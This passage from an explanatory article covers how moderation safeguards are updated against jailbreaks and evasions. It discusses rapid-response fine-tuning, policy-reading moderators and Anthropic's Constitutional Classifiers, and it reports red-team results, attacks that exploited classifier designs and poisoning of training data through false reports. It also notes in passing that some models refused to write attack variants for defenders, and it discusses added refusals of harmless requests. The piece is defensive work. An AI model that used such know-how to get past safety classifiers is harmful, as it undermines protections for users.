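4. They test it on more attacks of the same kind, on variants of that kind and on harmless requests.

The researchers compared five ways to update a safeguard against six kinds of jailbreak. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 worked best. With one example of each kind, it cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on variants of them. Search patterns written by a language model also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same kinds, but did much worse on the variants because, like word lists, they match exact strings.

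Most of the benefit of fine-tuning depended on the generated attacks. Without them, the attack success rate averaged 12% over both tests, compared with about 1.3% when training included 1,000 of each kind. All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, but fine-tuning added very few refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may cause more refusals on other harmless requests, because those used in training and testing came from the same collection.

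The variants were adaptations of attacks the defender had seen, so the experiment doesn't test protection against new kinds of attack. The method also requires someone to recognise a successful attack afterwards, with a slower check or human review, and this is the hardest step for "the kettle".

Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits attacks that do little harm each time they succeed, because the defender can learn from early failures before much damage occurs. Many insults do little harm individually, but publishing a threat that includes someone's home address even once may put that person in danger.

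Developers may also have trouble finding a model that will write the variations. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models refused this task, so the researchers used Gemini, whose safety filters are adjustable. A site that asks a model to imitate abuse could get similar refusals.

### Models that read the policy

A site with an LLM moderator can also update it by rewriting the policy it follows, without collecting attacks. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such moderators with open weights, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason about how the policy applies before they decide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can update that tool's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

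OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from three tests. In the first, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The other two measure F1 on a 2022 moderation dataset that includes hate and harassment, and on ToxicChat, a set of people's messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Right on all policies | 2022 collection | ToxicChat |
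|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |

The 46.3% could still reflect high accuracy on each policy. If a model applied ten policies and got each right 93% of the time independently, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The tests partly concern toxicity, but none measured whether editing a policy stops a new evasion.

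OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about a policy also takes time and computing power, and in some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. The company therefore screens some content with small, fast classifiers and sends only part of it to Safety Reasoner. An evasion that gets past the fast classifier never reaches the model that reads the policy.

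Newer models are designed to need less computation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and can either answer at once or explain its reasoning first. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) give an encoder definitions of the kinds of harm along with the text. The encoder has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion in the usual safeguard models, and they report accuracy close to that of much larger models.

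Majumdar and colleagues tested written policies more realistically, on a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 when given Bluesky's full policy and 0.59 when given examples of past decisions instead. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. These scores are uncertain because the sample contained only about 27 violations, and Gemini missed a third of them even with the full policy. Using examples was also slower. Gemma 4 processed about 10 posts a minute with examples, compared with about 49 with the full policy.

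Some safety models follow a new policy poorly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts the gpt-oss-safeguard models with "prebaked" ones such as Llama Guard, which come with their own definitions of harm. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own definitions and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it was built from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. A developer should check that a policy edit changes a model's decisions before relying on the edit as a fix. Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes.

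Someone also has to write the new policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this by searching the web and drafting rules from what it finds. In several areas, its rules worked about as well as policy sections written by experts. Like looking up new slang, the system can help only after someone has described the problem publicly.

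### Training data written from rules

Constitutional Classifiers use written rules to generate training data. Anthropic developed them to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted subjects, and a language model generated requests and answers on each. Other programs then translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreak methods. A developer can respond to a new kind of harm by changing the constitution, generating new data and retraining the classifiers.

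Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page reports that, in an automated test on chemical weapons, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts left out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Adding the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which was not a statistically significant increase. An earlier version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people, but refused far more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one person in a later public contest found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions.

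*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repaired weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Two kinds of attack worked partly because one classifier read the user's request and another read the chatbot's answer. The researchers replaced these two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

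The final version first screens all conversations using little computing power, then sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to computing costs. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all the target questions in full detail.

None of these figures measures toxicity. People largely agree on whether a text explains how to make a nerve agent, but they often disagree about an insult, so a toxicity classifier trained this way might produce many more false alarms. A jailbreaker also needs a long, accurate answer, while an abuser can fit a threat into a few words. The repair may apply to toxicity classifiers better than the numbers do. It gave the classifier missing context, and a comment site might similarly show its classifier the post that a reply answers. However, Yue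 and Vance found that such context can also increase errors.

For a comment site, the two approaches differ mainly in speed and running costs. A policy edit takes effect with the next comment, but the model must read the policy every time. Generating data and retraining takes longer, but the resulting classifier is cheaper to run. Both let a site act on a harm before it has collected examples. Neither supplies the meaning of a new coded word, and a constitution that describes threats won't prepare a classifier for threats written vertically unless the developers also generate vertical text.

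### Bad reports and bad repairs

If a site automatically retrains its classifier on user reports, people can corrupt the training data. A group might report every comment by a rival football club's supporters, and the retrained classifier could start to treat the club's name as abusive. Attackers could also try to get abusive posts labelled harmless. *Rapid Poison* studies both kinds of damage in the procedure that Peng and colleagues proposed, measuring them as false alarms and missed attacks. Proliferation makes such corruption worse, because a language model could turn one mislabelled comment into 1,000 wrong training examples.

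Voting among similar cases can have the same problem. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can amplify a labelling mistake and outvote better examples. They advise keeping cases distinct, which would also prevent a hundred copies of one false report from counting a hundred times.

A site can therefore use reports to decide which comments moderators read, but it shouldn't use them as training labels. Moderators should judge each reported comment without knowing how many people reported it. Developers also need a set of comments with trusted labels that reports can't change, so they can compare each new classifier with the old one and go back to the old one if the new one is worse.

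A fix made in good faith can also flag too many harmless comments. Suppose a new rule catches 180 of the 200 daily comments that use a trick, but also flags 0.1% of the imaginary site's 980,000 harmless comments. That adds 980 false flags, so more than four in five of the rule's flags are wrong. The site might accept this for a week if people are using the trick to post threats, but not if they are using it to post mild insults.

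Before releasing a repair, developers can test it on older attacks, on ordinary comments, and on examples of the new attack that they didn't use to build it. The ordinary comments should include innocent uses of whatever the repair looks for, such as a comment about making tea, a pupil asking others to stop using the nickname, or a name that mixes alphabets. Sharma and colleagues listed permitted subjects in their constitution for a similar reason, to limit unnecessary refusals.

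Developers can then run the repaired classifier on live comments without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did with chatbot traffic. Moderators read a sample of the comments it would have flagged and estimate how many are false alarms before any user is affected. During a wave of threats, the site may not have time for this test, and can use an emergency rule to send matching posts to review in the meantime. The rule should have an expiry date, because a word used as an insult may return to its ordinary meaning within months.
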